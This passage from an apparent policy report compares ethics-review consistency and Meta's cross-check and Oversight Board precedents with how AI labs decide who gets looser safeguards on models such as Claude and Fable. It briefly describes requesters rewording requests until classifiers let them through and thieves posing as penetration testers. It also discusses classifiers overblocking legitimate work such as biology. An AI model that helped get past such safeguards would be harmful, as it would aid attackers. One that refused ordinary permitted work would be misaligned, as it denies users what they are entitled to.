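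An applicant who gets only a yes or no has to judge the lab from its decisions without seeing its reasons, and the British committees agreed more on decisions than on reasons. Two reviewers might both refuse a testing firm, one because its client reference looked weak and the other because they didn't like its customers. The firm could get a stronger reference within a week, but it might never overcome the objection to its customers.

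### Agreement corrected for chance

Most of these exercises used a single application, so they can't show how often committees disagree in general. Angell and colleagues sent each of 18 applications to the same three English committees between February 2004 and February 2005. For each application, only one committee's decision counted. The other two received it among their ordinary work, with no label saying it was a dummy.

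All three committees gave the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. That sounds respectable, but most of their decisions were provisional, and committees that nearly always give the same answer will often agree by accident. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The published decisions are enough to calculate kappa by hand. Angell and colleagues counted the only favorable decision as provisional, which brings the number of unanimous applications to 12.

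Three committees form three pairs, so 18 applications give 54 pairs of decisions. The committees were unanimous on 12 applications, which gives 36 matching pairs. On five others, two committees agreed and the third didn't, which adds five more. All three differed on the last application, so 41 of the 54 pairs match, or 76%.

There were also 54 individual decisions, of which 43 were provisional, nine were unfavorable and two put the application outside the committee's remit. If someone drew two decisions at random in those proportions, the chance of a match would be

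(43/54)² + (9/54)² + (2/54)² = 0.66.

Without rounding the intermediate steps, kappa is 0.285, close to the published 0.286. The committees achieved a little over a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance, which Angell and colleagues describe as "slight". With only 18 applications, their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the true agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly good.

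The pairs disagreed the other 24% of the time. If every application had one right answer, at least one of the two decisions in each disagreement was wrong, so at least 12% of all the decisions were wrong.

The correction would matter a lot for a lab that approves most applicants. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of applications at random, without reading them. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the lab's actual reviewers approved at the same rate and agreed on 85% of applications, kappa would be only 0.17. Kappa can also be a harsh measure when refusals are rare, because a few disagreements lower it sharply. A lab should publish both raw agreement and kappa, along with how many applications each reviewer approved.

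### When boards may reasonably differ

Some differences between boards are defensible. One hospital may have no intensive care unit for children, another may serve many patients who don't read English, and state laws differ on when a minor can consent to treatment. A board that treats a study differently because of a local condition should be able to name that condition, and other boards facing the same one should respond similarly.

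It is harder to think of a local fact that would make a genetic study high-risk in one city and minimal-risk in another. One possibility is a community so small that neighbors could work out who took part. But local differences seem unlikely to fully explain why 31 boards' risk ratings spanned the whole range.

Boards can also disagree about ethics without anyone being careless. Angell and colleagues cite earlier authors who distinguish differences in moral judgment, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, from irrationality, carelessness and conflicts of interest. The dispute over opt-out consent seems to be a moral one. Reasonable people can think that enrolling a baby in any randomized trial requires a signature, or that a signature adds nothing when both treatments are already in ordinary use.

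*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) describes a "decision-maker's dilemma". A board can follow something like an algorithm, which gives consistent answers but leaves out much that matters morally, or it can use discretion, which accounts for more of what matters but produces inconsistent decisions. The article compares ethics review with criminal sentencing and favors discretion, with some safeguards.

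That defense works best when decisions vary because the cases vary. In the British experiments the case was always the same, so the differences had to come from the committees or from what happened in the meeting. Discretion may still be worth having, because a committee can respond to an unusual study in a way that a checklist can't. But it also places a burden on the applicant, and someone has to measure both the benefit and the burden. McWhirter and Eckstein accept that committees can justifiably disagree, but note that Australian institutions don't have to provide an appeal and that committees' decision-making isn't public.

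None of these studies had an agreed right answer. The three committees that rejected opt-out consent may have been the only ones to get it right, and nobody can say whether the boards that rated the genetic study high-risk were too cautious or the others too relaxed. High agreement wouldn't prove much either, because boards could agree by all skipping the same difficult question. Lidz and colleagues found that panels consistently discussed the consent form, but half the reviews didn't compare the study's risks with its benefits, though weighing them is one of a board's main duties. Where the risk was more than minimal, 21% of reviews didn't address how to reduce it.

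British committees showed a similar preoccupation. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) examined the 54 letters that three committees wrote about 18 applications and found that informed consent was the most common concern. Consent deserves attention, but committees may also focus on it because every member can read and improve a form, whatever their expertise. A lab's reviewers might similarly spend their time on certificates and registration numbers because those are easy to check.

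For a lab, the equivalent of a local difference is a relevant fact about the applicant. Anthropic can consistently treat two testing firms differently if one works in a country whose government could force it to hand over access and the other doesn't. But if both work in the same city with the same credentials and customers, and one gets approved because its application went to a more lenient reviewer, no relevant fact justifies the difference.

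### One board for all sites

The United States has since replaced much of this duplicate review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, describes two requirements in *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research*. From January 25, 2018, NIH required a single board for studies that follow the same protocol at several sites. From January 20, 2020, the revised Common Rule extended the requirement to most federally funded research involving more than one institution. Exceptions include studies for which the law requires more than one review, according to Northwestern University's guidance for its researchers.

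The hospitals sign agreements to rely on one board's decision, but they must still handle local matters such as training and state law. *Single IRB Concerns Include IT Limitations, Process Variations* (2022) lists consistency, standardization, speed and simplification among the reported benefits. The reported problems include poor communication, uncertainty at local institutions and the timeliness of review, so speed is reported as both a benefit and a problem. Part of the explanation may be that some institutions kept duplicating the work, which was still a problem four years after the NIH requirement took effect.

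These reports describe how people experienced the change and don't compare the quality of decisions before and after it. The change does guarantee one kind of consistency, since all the hospitals in a study now get the same ethical decision. If the cystic fibrosis study had gone to one board, every center would have had the same risk rating, whether minimal or high, and nobody would have seen the other 30 opinions.

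Using a single board for a study removes disagreement between the hospitals taking part, which is the kind researchers find most exasperating. But it may not remove unfairness between research teams, because two similar studies can still go to different boards and get different answers.

Each lab is already in this position. Only Anthropic decides who gets looser safeguards on Claude, so no applicant receives two conflicting decisions on the same request. Any disagreement among its reviewers stays inside the company. Disagreement between labs is easier to see. For example, an independent open-source maintainer can apply for looser safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos models but not on OpenAI's best ones. As with local review, this could be because the models really differ or just because one company is more cautious.

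### Whether a written rule gets the same answer every time

A fixed policy should be more consistent than case-by-case authorization because everyone applies the same words, but the experience of the ethics committees, which also had written rules, suggests that this doesn't guarantee consistency. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees interpreted the word "storage" in the British law on human tissue differently. According to the administrator's reports on five other exercises, committees didn't explicitly refer to HRA guidance, even though specific guidance on those topics existed. Many of the Australian committees didn't expressly link their decisions to legislation or to the National Statement, the country's ethical guidelines for research.

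A written rule produces agreement only if people consult it and its wording settles the case. A cap of 75 users settles cases much better than a ban on "abusive" activity.

Software removes some of the variation. A classifier doesn't get tired late in the afternoon, and it normally gives the same answer to exactly the same text. But a penetration tester cares about whether similar cases get the same answer, even when they are worded differently. Two testers with the same job may describe it differently, and one may get blocked. A tester and a thief who use the same words may also get the same answer.

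Different models can also apply the same policy differently. Fable 5.1 might accept an unsupported claim to have the owner's permission that Opus 5 would reject, since Opus 5 accepted such claims somewhat less readily in Anthropic's tests. Two of the company's tools can also give different results for the same session. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked some sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive, though some of those blocks were deliberate because of the safety margin.

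Training a classifier on an ambiguous rule selects one reading of the rule, though not necessarily the best one. Suppose half of careful readers would say that a certain request breaks the rule and half would say it doesn't. The training examples will push the classifier toward one of these readings, which it will then apply to every user. The result is consistent, but for users whose requests are wrongly refused, it may be as arbitrary as a single ethics committee's decision.

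Consistency also makes mistakes spread further. If 12 committees decide separately, a bad argument that persuades one of them may fail with the other 11. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology in Fable 5, the block reached every biology student who used the model. On the other hand, a mistake that affects everyone is easier to notice, and Anthropic could correct much of it by retraining one classifier, while retraining 67 committees would take more than a few weeks.

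A fixed policy enforced by software is probably more consistent than individual review for requests that are clear from their text, such as a demand for ransomware. The advantage shrinks when the answer depends on a vague word, and it mostly disappears when the answer depends on who is asking. In that last case, a reviewer who checks a public registry may treat two similar firms more alike than a classifier would, because the classifier reacts to how each firm's staff phrase their requests.

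### Tests a lab could run

A lab could fairly easily copy the experiment with premature babies by taking real applications at random and sending each to a second reviewer through the ordinary queue. Neither reviewer should know about the other, and if their decisions differ, the firm should get the more favorable one. An application from an invented company wouldn't work well, because Anthropic's reviewers look for applicants in public registries and wouldn't find it.

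The sample has to be much larger than 18. If two reviewers agree on about 80% of applications, a sample of 18 estimates the true agreement rate only to within about 18 percentage points either way, while a sample of 200 narrows that to 5 or 6. At $200 per review, as in the earlier invented example, 200 second reviews would cost $40,000.

The reviewers should also write down their reasons before anyone compares their decisions. Otherwise the lab would miss the problem found in the British minutes, where committees reached the same opinion for different reasons. If two reviewers refuse the same firm for unrelated reasons, the firm can't know what to fix, and the lab probably doesn't know what its own requirement means.

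A useful variation on the Australian exercise would be to change one fact and leave the rest alone. In a paper exercise with no access at stake, a lab could give some reviewers a past application with a client reference and others the same application without it. If reviewers approve both versions equally often, the reference isn't affecting decisions, and the lab could stop asking for it or find out why reviewers ignore it. If changing only the firm's name has a large effect on approvals, the lab has a more serious problem.

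To test a classifier the same way, someone could write the exploit request in 50 different ways, keeping the task and the stated authorization the same, and count how often the answer changes. Rerunning the same 50 versions after each update would separate deliberate changes in the rule from differences caused by wording. This test needs no applicants or reviewers, and outsiders can run it on the public version of a model.

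Written rules also need people to apply them. A lab could have several readers apply a rule to the same conversations, rewrite the clauses they disagree on, and then test the new text with different readers and conversations. The same before-and-after test would work for other remedies, such as the proposal in *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* that boards compile summaries of their past decisions. A lab shouldn't choose a version based only on kappa, a measure of agreement between readers, because a flat ban on exploits would score close to 1 and still block every penetration tester.

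## Precedent and escalation on social media platforms

Facebook learned early that moderators who share a rule may still disagree about what it means. When Dave Willner joined its small moderation team in November 2009, the internal guidance was about a page long. He remembered it as a list of things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", with no explanation. Charlotte Willner, who had started a year earlier, had learned the job mostly from a shorter rule, "Feel bad? Take it down."

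Removing whatever makes moderators feel bad can work for a few people who feel bad about the same things. But Facebook was outsourcing moderation through a new office in Dublin and adding a team in Hyderabad, and its users were no longer mostly American students. Dave Willner expected that 40 students told to delete all racist speech would disagree about what was racist. So in 2009 he drafted about 15,000 words of rules meant to produce the same decision regardless of who was moderating. By 2018 the rulebook was over 80 pages long.

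The team drafted rules by replacing value judgments with things a moderator could see. Willner explained that people can't reliably delete photos of "ugly clothes" but can delete photos with orange hats in them. For threats, the team listed four details (time, place, method and target), and moderators removed a post if it specified any three of them.

YouTube's rules also expanded, from a one-page list in mid-2006 to a six-page booklet within months, and exceptions accumulated as uploads grew. One exception came from a video of an Egyptian protester being beaten, which YouTube removed in 2007 for being violent. When the company learned that the video documented a human rights abuse, it restored the video and wrote an exception to the rule on violence.

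Whether a post is bullying depends on the history between two people, which a moderator can't see in a report. Jud Hoffman, who managed Facebook's global policy, said the team generally chose to believe private individuals who said that a post was about them and that they didn't like it. He was sure that people took advantage of this. AI labs likewise can't see whether a system's owner has consented, and believing every user who claims consent is much more dangerous when the result is an exploit rather than a deleted post.

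Detailed rules were cheaper to apply to a growing number of posts, as the cost argument for rules predicts, but they led to wrong decisions in unusual cases. The platforms reserved contextual judgment for a small share of those cases and let only a few people exercise it.

### The steps of escalation at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up and funds the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions. In December 2022, the board reported in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* that Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even if 99% of those decisions were right, Meta would be making a million mistakes a day.

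For most posts, software or a reviewer applies the detailed rules and either removes a post that breaks them or adds a warning screen. But Meta reserves some rules, including part of its ban on threats against law enforcement officials, for specialists who can take more context into account.

Posts can reach the specialists through cross-check, a program of extra reviews meant to prevent wrongful removals. Meta has run some form of it since 2013. A post enters the program because of who wrote it or because ranking software selects it based on factors such as how sensitive the topic is, how many people will probably see the post, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong. In October 2021, about 660,000 users and other entities were on the lists for guaranteed extra review, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

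A post from a listed account could go through five steps:

1. Software or a reviewer finds that the post breaks a rule. Anyone else's post might come down at this point, but this one stays up.
2. A regional team that knows the language and the country reviews it.
3. A central team called Early Response reviews it. This team can apply the reserved rules and grant exceptions, but it depends on the regional team for translation and local context.
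4. If the case is very hard or risky for the company, Early Response brings in policy experts and the legal, communications and public policy teams.
5. On rare occasions, senior executives decide.

If any reviewer finds no violation, the process stops and the post stays up. This protects innocent posts well, but each review is another chance to clear a harmful post by mistake. Suppose each reviewer mistakenly clears one harmful post in ten, independently of the others. After two extra reviews, 19% of harmful posts would still be up, and after four, 34%. A lab that put refused applications through a similar series of reviews, where any approval is final, would wrongly approve more thieves with each review it added.

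The Oversight Board reported that only about 0.01% of the content Meta had identified for enforcement went through cross-check to reviewers who could apply the contextual rules. If that share refers to the 100 million daily enforcement attempts, it comes to about 10,000 a day.

### Exceptions for newsworthy posts

In 2016 Facebook mistakenly removed "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in Vietnam. After worldwide criticism, the company, now called Meta, introduced its best-known exception, an allowance for newsworthy posts that break a rule.

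Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* describes how the company weighs the public interest in a post against the risk of harm. Meta considers whether the country is at war or holding an election, whether its press is free, and whether the post concerns politics. In Colombia, for example, news outlets shared a video of alleged police brutality in which someone used a slur. Meta would have removed the video under its hate speech rule, but allowed it. Because the video was also graphic, Meta limited it to adults and put it behind a warning screen.

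Most allowances cover one post. A "scaled" allowance covers something like a phrase, wherever it appears.

| Year ending June 1 | Allowances | Scaled allowances | For politicians' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | Not given | 13 |
| 2023 | 69 | 17 | 9 |
| 2024 | 32 | 6 | 14 |
| 2025 | 44 | 6 | 20 |

These numbers are tiny for a company of Meta's size. They count only exceptions granted, so they leave out deserving posts that never reached anyone who could grant one. Politicians' share rose from 19% to 45% over the period. That may reflect the many elections of 2024, but politicians are also among the groups on the cross-check lists, so their posts are more likely to reach the people who grant exceptions. A scaled allowance is close to a rule, since it can cover later posts without anyone weighing the interests again.

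### Whom cross-check served

Posts from listed accounts stayed up while they waited for review. Meta aimed for the regional team to decide within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the possible violation. But according to the Oversight Board, a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days in the United States and about 17 in Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait was 222 days.

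People mostly see a post while it is new, so a delay like this can help the poster almost as much as an approval. When the soccer star Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of someone without that person's consent, it stayed online for over a day and collected 56 million views, according to press reports cited by the Board. Meta attributed the delay in removing it to a backlog.

The extra reviews did correct a lot of errors. Among posts from listed accounts, reviewers reversed the first decision in 30% to 90% of cases, depending on the period. Among posts picked by the ranking software, they reversed 70% to 80%. But Meta hadn't hired enough people to review all of the software's picks. If nobody reached one within two to four days, Meta applied the original decision. If 1,000 posts ran out of time and 70% of them were innocent, Meta would have wrongly acted on 700. (The true share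 could be lower, because reviewers started with the posts that the software ranked highest.)

Meta told the Board that the program protected people such as journalists in war zones. The Board found the program "more directly structured and calibrated to satisfy business concerns". Meta gave its highest sensitivity tag to accounts where a mistake might bring a complaint to the chief executive or chief operating officer, but it had no systematic way to identify which journalists or human rights defenders in a country belonged on the lists.

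The Board never saw the names on those lists. After almost five months, Meta gave it only limited data about each entry, such as the type of account and the country, so the Board couldn't compare the number of protected journalists with the number of protected celebrities or advertisers. Its finding therefore rests mainly on how Meta designed the program. Meta also had no data showing that cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones, although accuracy was the purpose of the program.

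Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everybody. The Board called this misleading, because only a small share of posts reached a reviewer who could apply every policy. Labs could easily end up in the same position. OpenAI's special program for life science institutions and Google's Fairwind both start with a customer's account team, so a large customer already has someone to ask when a case doesn't fit the form, but a small testing firm does not.

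### Cross-check since 2022

Meta accepted some of the Board's 32 recommendations. It agreed to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed in the public interest, where it could tell them apart, and to ask civil society groups to help find the public-interest accounts. But Meta declined to publish its detailed criteria or let users apply for protection, because both would help people manipulate the system. Anthropic publishes a list of accepted evidence and takes applications, an approach Meta considered unworkable. Anthropic may be able to do this because it can demand a government ID and a company registration, and has far fewer applicants than Meta has users.

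Meta also said it had let so few people use contextual judgment because "quality and consistency of review suffers" when larger groups make these decisions. It agreed to consider letting more reviewers use such judgment where it could first show that their decisions were consistent.

In March 2025 Meta's cross-check team asked the Oversight Board how to cover more users. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, one result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers and uses the majority decision. Meta's specialists still review the most sensitive posts, such as those involving journalism or activism.

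Voting works well against careless mistakes. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Voting does little when most reviewers misread the rule in the same way, or when none of them can see the fact that matters, such as whether the owner of the target system consented to a requested exploit.

Meta has since handed more of the routine work to AI. It said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use more advanced AI systems in enforcement. By the second quarter, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, large language models had helped reduce the share of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

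In March, Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. With 200 billion pieces of content, 0.1% is 200 million, or more than two million a day. The percentage is a share of everything users posted, most of which nobody would want to remove, so it doesn't measure what share of removals were mistakes. A lab that reported wrongful refusals as a share of all conversations would also report a low rate, even if it blocked most penetration testers.

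Complaints about particular mistakes continued. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about protecting elections, prompted by Meta's handling of elections in Brazil and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches while critics complained of suppression. Outsiders have a hard time telling a glitch from suppression if a company gives no specific reasons for a removal.

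The Board has also moved on from reviewing posts to reviewing bans of whole accounts, which are closer to a lab's decision to withdraw a grant. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reported in June that the Board had "due process concerns" about Meta's bans. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026) describes another ban, which the Board took up on December 2, of an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture.

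### Why one decision constrains the next

A child who has to wear short trousers to school may object that an older brother got long ones at the same age. Schauer uses this example in *Precedent* (1987) to show what is peculiar about arguments from precedent. The child offers the brother's treatment as a reason simply because it happened, without claiming that long trousers are better.

This separates precedent from learning by experience. A reviewer who follows an old decision because its reasoning is convincing is relying on that reasoning, not on precedent. Precedent matters when the reviewer thinks the old decision was wrong, or at least doubtful, and still gives it weight.

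Precedent also constrains the person who decides first. Suppose a testing firm registered eight months ago, and Anthropic's reviewer wants to waive the one-year registration requirement because the firm is obviously good. If the decision will count as a precedent, the reviewer has to consider which other young firms, including less obviously good ones, will be entitled to the same treatment, and may then refuse a firm that deserved approval. The benefit of precedent is that similar firms get similar answers, applicants can predict those answers, and reviewers don't have to reargue every question.

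No two cases are identical, so someone has to decide which similarities count. Schauer argues that the facts alone can't determine this. In a 2026 decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. That reason would also apply to a real video containing the same hate speech, but not to a deepfake of another politician calling for lower taxes, even though the second deepfake might look more like the original.

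A decision recorded without reasons is therefore a poor precedent. If a lab records only that it approved a firm in May, a reviewer in November can't tell whether the lab did so because of the firm's certificates, its customers or the weaker model available at the time. Some precedents would also expire sooner than others. A ruling that a redacted client report counts as proof of past work could stay valid for years, but one on exploit development might be outdated once the next model is released.

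### A few decisions for hundreds of thousands of appeals

The Oversight Board's charter treats earlier decisions as highly persuasive precedent when the facts and policies are substantially similar, but leaves the Board free to depart from them. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, whether they come from a full review, an expedited review in an emergency, or a short summary issued after Meta has reversed its own decision on a post the Board selected.

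In its cross-check opinion, the Oversight Board also cited its own cases as evidence rather than as binding precedent. It recalled three posts that Meta had wrongly removed: an Indigenous artist's work, a news report mentioning the Taliban, and a picture showing symptoms of breast cancer. It noted that Meta had recognized such errors only after the Board raised the cases. The Board used them to support the claim that Meta's ordinary review fails the people cross-check was supposed to protect.

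The Oversight Board decides very few of the cases users submit. Its *Q4 2022 transparency report* lists 193,137 cases submitted by users and five case decisions that quarter, or about one decision for every 39,000 submissions. Users submitted about 524,000 appeals between the last quarter of 2020 and June 2021, and the Board had decided 11 cases by the end of June. It took 74 days on average to reach and implement a decision. The Board overturned Meta in eight of the 11 cases (73%), but it chooses which cases to hear, so this figure doesn't measure Meta's overall error rate.

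Because there are so few decisions, their value depends on how they affect other posts. Under the charter, Meta looks for identical content in a parallel context and considers whether it is technically and operationally feasible to treat it the same way. Requiring a parallel context makes sense because the same slur can appear in an insult and in a complaint about the insult.

Meta keeps banks of banned images and uses matching software to remove copies automatically, so one decision to ban an image applies to every copy. A reviewer once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank. Of the 215 people who appealed the resulting removals, 98% won, yet the image stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took the case. The mistaken ban worked as a nearly perfect precedent, and the successful appeals had no effect on the next user who posted the cartoon.

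Labs could make the same mistake with the forms that approved users fill out to report false positives. If an engineer unblocks one tester's request and nobody changes the classifier, the next tester has to file the same report. A lab could require staff to review the underlying rule after, say, five similar reports have succeeded.

### Whether deciding single cases is the right approach

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that most of what users experience follows from choices made in advance about how software ranks posts, how certain it must be before it removes one, and where the company assigns its reviewers. Douek thinks people are wrong to picture moderation as a court that hears one post after another. An appeal can correct one result without revealing any of the earlier choices. Douek therefore wants oversight to focus on the system's design before errors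 happen, and considers more appeals a poor substitute.

An appeals panel could not tell from a single appeal whether Fable's safety margin is the right width. It could review one blocked request, agree that it was harmless and unblock it. But Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose, so the panel would need to know how many harmless and how many harmful requests the margin blocks.

Single cases can also mislead the people who make rules from them. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), warns that a vivid case makes its own features seem more common than they are. The Oversight Board's cases aren't typical and aren't meant to be. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) says that a focus on elections influenced which cases the Board chose in 2024.

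*Actually existing platform self-constraint up to a point* defends the Board but accepts that no such body can by itself solve the wider problems of governing a platform. After an emergency such as the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, a platform has to act before it has a suitable rule. A body like the Board can help turn the improvised response into a lasting rule.

The history of cross-check supports both sides. A single case exposed part of the system, because the Board first heard of the program when it was reviewing Meta's suspension of Donald Trump and asked whether his account had received special treatment. But the Board reviewed the program fully only after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents to the press. That review covered average waiting times and staffing problems and made 32 recommendations about design, so it looks much more like Douek's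 proposal than like a judgment.

Most of the Board's influence may come from such recommendations. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of them. For 80% of these, it committed either to implementing the recommendation or to exploring whether it could, which is a much weaker commitment. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) says that the Board's own structure repeats some of the design choices the Board criticized in cross-check.

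Individual review can handle more volume than the Board's numbers suggest. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this isn't the platforms' overall error rate either. The platforms also don't have to follow its decisions. Still, thousands of decisions a year can reveal patterns in a platform's errors that five a quarter can't.

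A lab could combine the two kinds of oversight by using appeals to find suspicious patterns, then checking whether those patterns hold in a random sample of blocked requests. Appeals alone would overrepresent professionals who know that a block is wrong and have time to complain.

### Precedents that stay inside

Institutions can follow precedent without publishing anything. For *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), the sociologist Laura Stark sat in on institutional review board meetings and found that members relied on what she calls local precedents. When a new study resembled one they had already discussed, they tended to decide it the same way. This saved time and made each board's decisions more consistent. It also helps explain why boards disagree with one another so much, since each has its own past decisions to follow.

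Local precedent can depend on which cases a board happened to see first. If a board's first study with opt-out consent was badly designed, its members might distrust opt-out consent for years, and a researcher across the country would not know why. Once the members who remember that study leave, the board may not know the reason either.

Microsoft makes the search for precedents an official step in reviewing its own AI projects. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* lists three triggers for a "sensitive use" review: the system might deny someone an important service such as housing or healthcare, create a serious risk of harm, or infringe human rights. An employee who notices one reports the project. A local specialist then gathers the facts, assesses the effects and checks past cases for guidance. If the specialist finds none, or the case needs more expertise, the case goes to a working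 group. Novel cases with a high impact can go up to senior leadership.

In Microsoft's example, a law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers during traffic stops, check people into prison, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The working group decided on each use separately. It declined to support the use in traffic stops because the technology wasn't mature enough to avoid harmful mistakes in uncontrolled conditions. It supported a trial of the two prison uses, with human control and staff training, and the agency had to come back before going any further.

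Microsoft's reason concerns how controlled the setting is, so a later reviewer could apply it to an airport gate or a football crowd. That makes it a much better precedent than "we turned down the police" or "we approved face recognition". If Microsoft had given one answer for the whole contract, its reason would have been hard to work out.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly 30% of them for custom systems built for customers. At about nine reviews a week, experienced staff could remember many of them, but a newcomer couldn't learn them all by talking to colleagues. The count doesn't show how often reviewers found a relevant precedent or whether they followed it. Microsoft rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard during that year, so some of the steps above may have changed.

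A lab could copy this quickly. For each decision, it would record the facts, the answer, the reason, and the model and safeguards in place at the time. Reviewers would have to search the record before deciding and explain any decision that departs from a closely matching case. But a private record constrains the lab only as much as the lab wants, because nobody outside can object if it drops an inconvenient precedent when a large customer applies.

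### What published decisions would give away

A small testing firm can read Anthropic's requirements, but it can't find out how reviewers have applied them. For example, it can't tell whether a client reference from a sister company counts, or whether a firm with two certified testers, one of them part-time, would be approved. Publishing a few decisions could let hundreds of applicants answer such questions themselves and spare reviewers some applications with no chance of approval.

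Secrecy creates other problems for the labs. Each has to discover on its own that a certain kind of business passes access on to outsiders. A lab accused of favoring its biggest customers also can't point to a record that shows otherwise. Meta was in this position with cross-check, and the lack of public criteria made the suspicion of favoritism easier to believe.

The thief would read the decisions too, and some details would help more than others:

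- Names of approved firms would give an attacker a list of accounts worth breaking into.
- Exact descriptions of accepted documents would show a forger what to copy, especially where the lab can't check them independently.
- Technical descriptions of approved work could reveal which requests the safeguards let through, or which of a client's systems are weak.

Publishing detailed reasons for a refusal would help the thief, just as sending them privately to an applicant would. Reasons based on facts that are hard to fake, such as a lapsed accreditation, are much safer to publish. Meta's objection to detailed criteria is strongest for characteristics people can manufacture, such as a large following.

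A lab could therefore publish a digest every few months, with names and technical details removed and similar cases combined. Some requesters would still be recognizable, for example if only a handful of companies test flight operating systems. The US tax agency similarly publishes its rulings for individual taxpayers without identifying details, but other taxpayers can't cite them as precedent. This informs people without binding the agency, and a lab that replaces its model every few months would probably want the same protection.

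The lab should also include some refusals in the digest. Applicants could learn from approvals what is sufficient, but only refusals, or approvals with conditions, show where the limit is.

### Stored cases as a guide for AI

Software could search for similar cases, and perhaps do some of the deciding. Feng and colleagues (2023) propose in *Case Repositories* a way to build a collection of cases for guiding AI models. They start with real questions that people might ask, have experts name the features that should affect the answer, use a language model to produce variations, and then ask members of the public to judge them. Having experts name the features deals with the problem Schauer identified, because it settles which similarities matter before anyone looks for similar cases.

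Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a related method in *Case Law Grounding*. For each new case, a person or a language model decides using similar past cases and their decisions, which the method retrieves. They compared this with the more usual approach of writing general guidelines, across five groups and two kinds of task. In four of the five groups, decisions based on past cases matched the group's own judgments significantly more often. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and 21 to 33 points when language models did. The results also favored requiring decision-makers to follow the chosen precedent over letting them treat it as advice.

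Those are large gains, and they make sense for norms that people recognize more easily than they can describe. But the test used models from 2023, and newer ones may benefit more from written guidelines. The test also measured agreement with a group, so if the group had been unfair, a more accurate method would have reproduced more of its unfairness.

The main danger with dual-use requests is in choosing which past cases count as similar. Software that compares wording would treat a security tester's request and a thief's as the same case, so approving one would set a precedent for the other. Each stored case would need to include what the lab had verified about the requester, and the software would have to reject a match when those facts were missing.

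The method looks more promising for assisting the people who review applications. The facts are already in the file, a reviewer can reject an earlier case that doesn't fit, and a mistake affects one firm before anyone repeats it. A lab could test the method on past applications with the decisions hidden. Half the reviewers would see the closest earlier cases, the other half would see only the written requirements, and the lab would compare how often the reviewers in each half agree with one another. If the reviewers with precedents agree more often, the lab should still check the cases where they followed an earlier decision that the other reviewers would have rejected.

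## Requesters who misstate or reshape their requests

Dishonest requesters can learn from published rules and decisions what is likely to be approved. Under a fixed policy, they can reword a request until it gets through. Each attempt takes seconds, and failure has almost no consequences. Under individual review, they have to deceive someone about who is asking or what the work is for, which takes days, usually requires an identity document, and leaves a record. But a successful lie gets them more access, because one approval can cover thousands of later requests.

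### Keeping to the letter of a rule

Some cars have contained defeat devices, software that cuts emissions only during an official test. The cars passed, and the air was no cleaner.

People also adjust their behavior to fit a threshold. Banks in the United States have to report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones. Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, so investigators now have to show why a customer made several deposits, which is the kind of judgment a fixed threshold was supposed to avoid.

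Export controls on AI chips faced a similar problem. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which exporters labeled shipments as bound for Malaysia or Singapore. According to prosecutors, exports to those countries did not require a license at the time. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licenses for exports to both countries and three others, unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States.

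Later that month, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) described a CBS News investigation, which found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. On paper, a company like that might fit the new exception. An official can look up a company's headquarters in minutes, but the rule is meant to establish who will end up using the chips, which is much harder to find out.

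A lab can close such gaps faster than a government can. But when Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, the classifier also blocked ordinary coding more often.

### A fake company and three ethics boards

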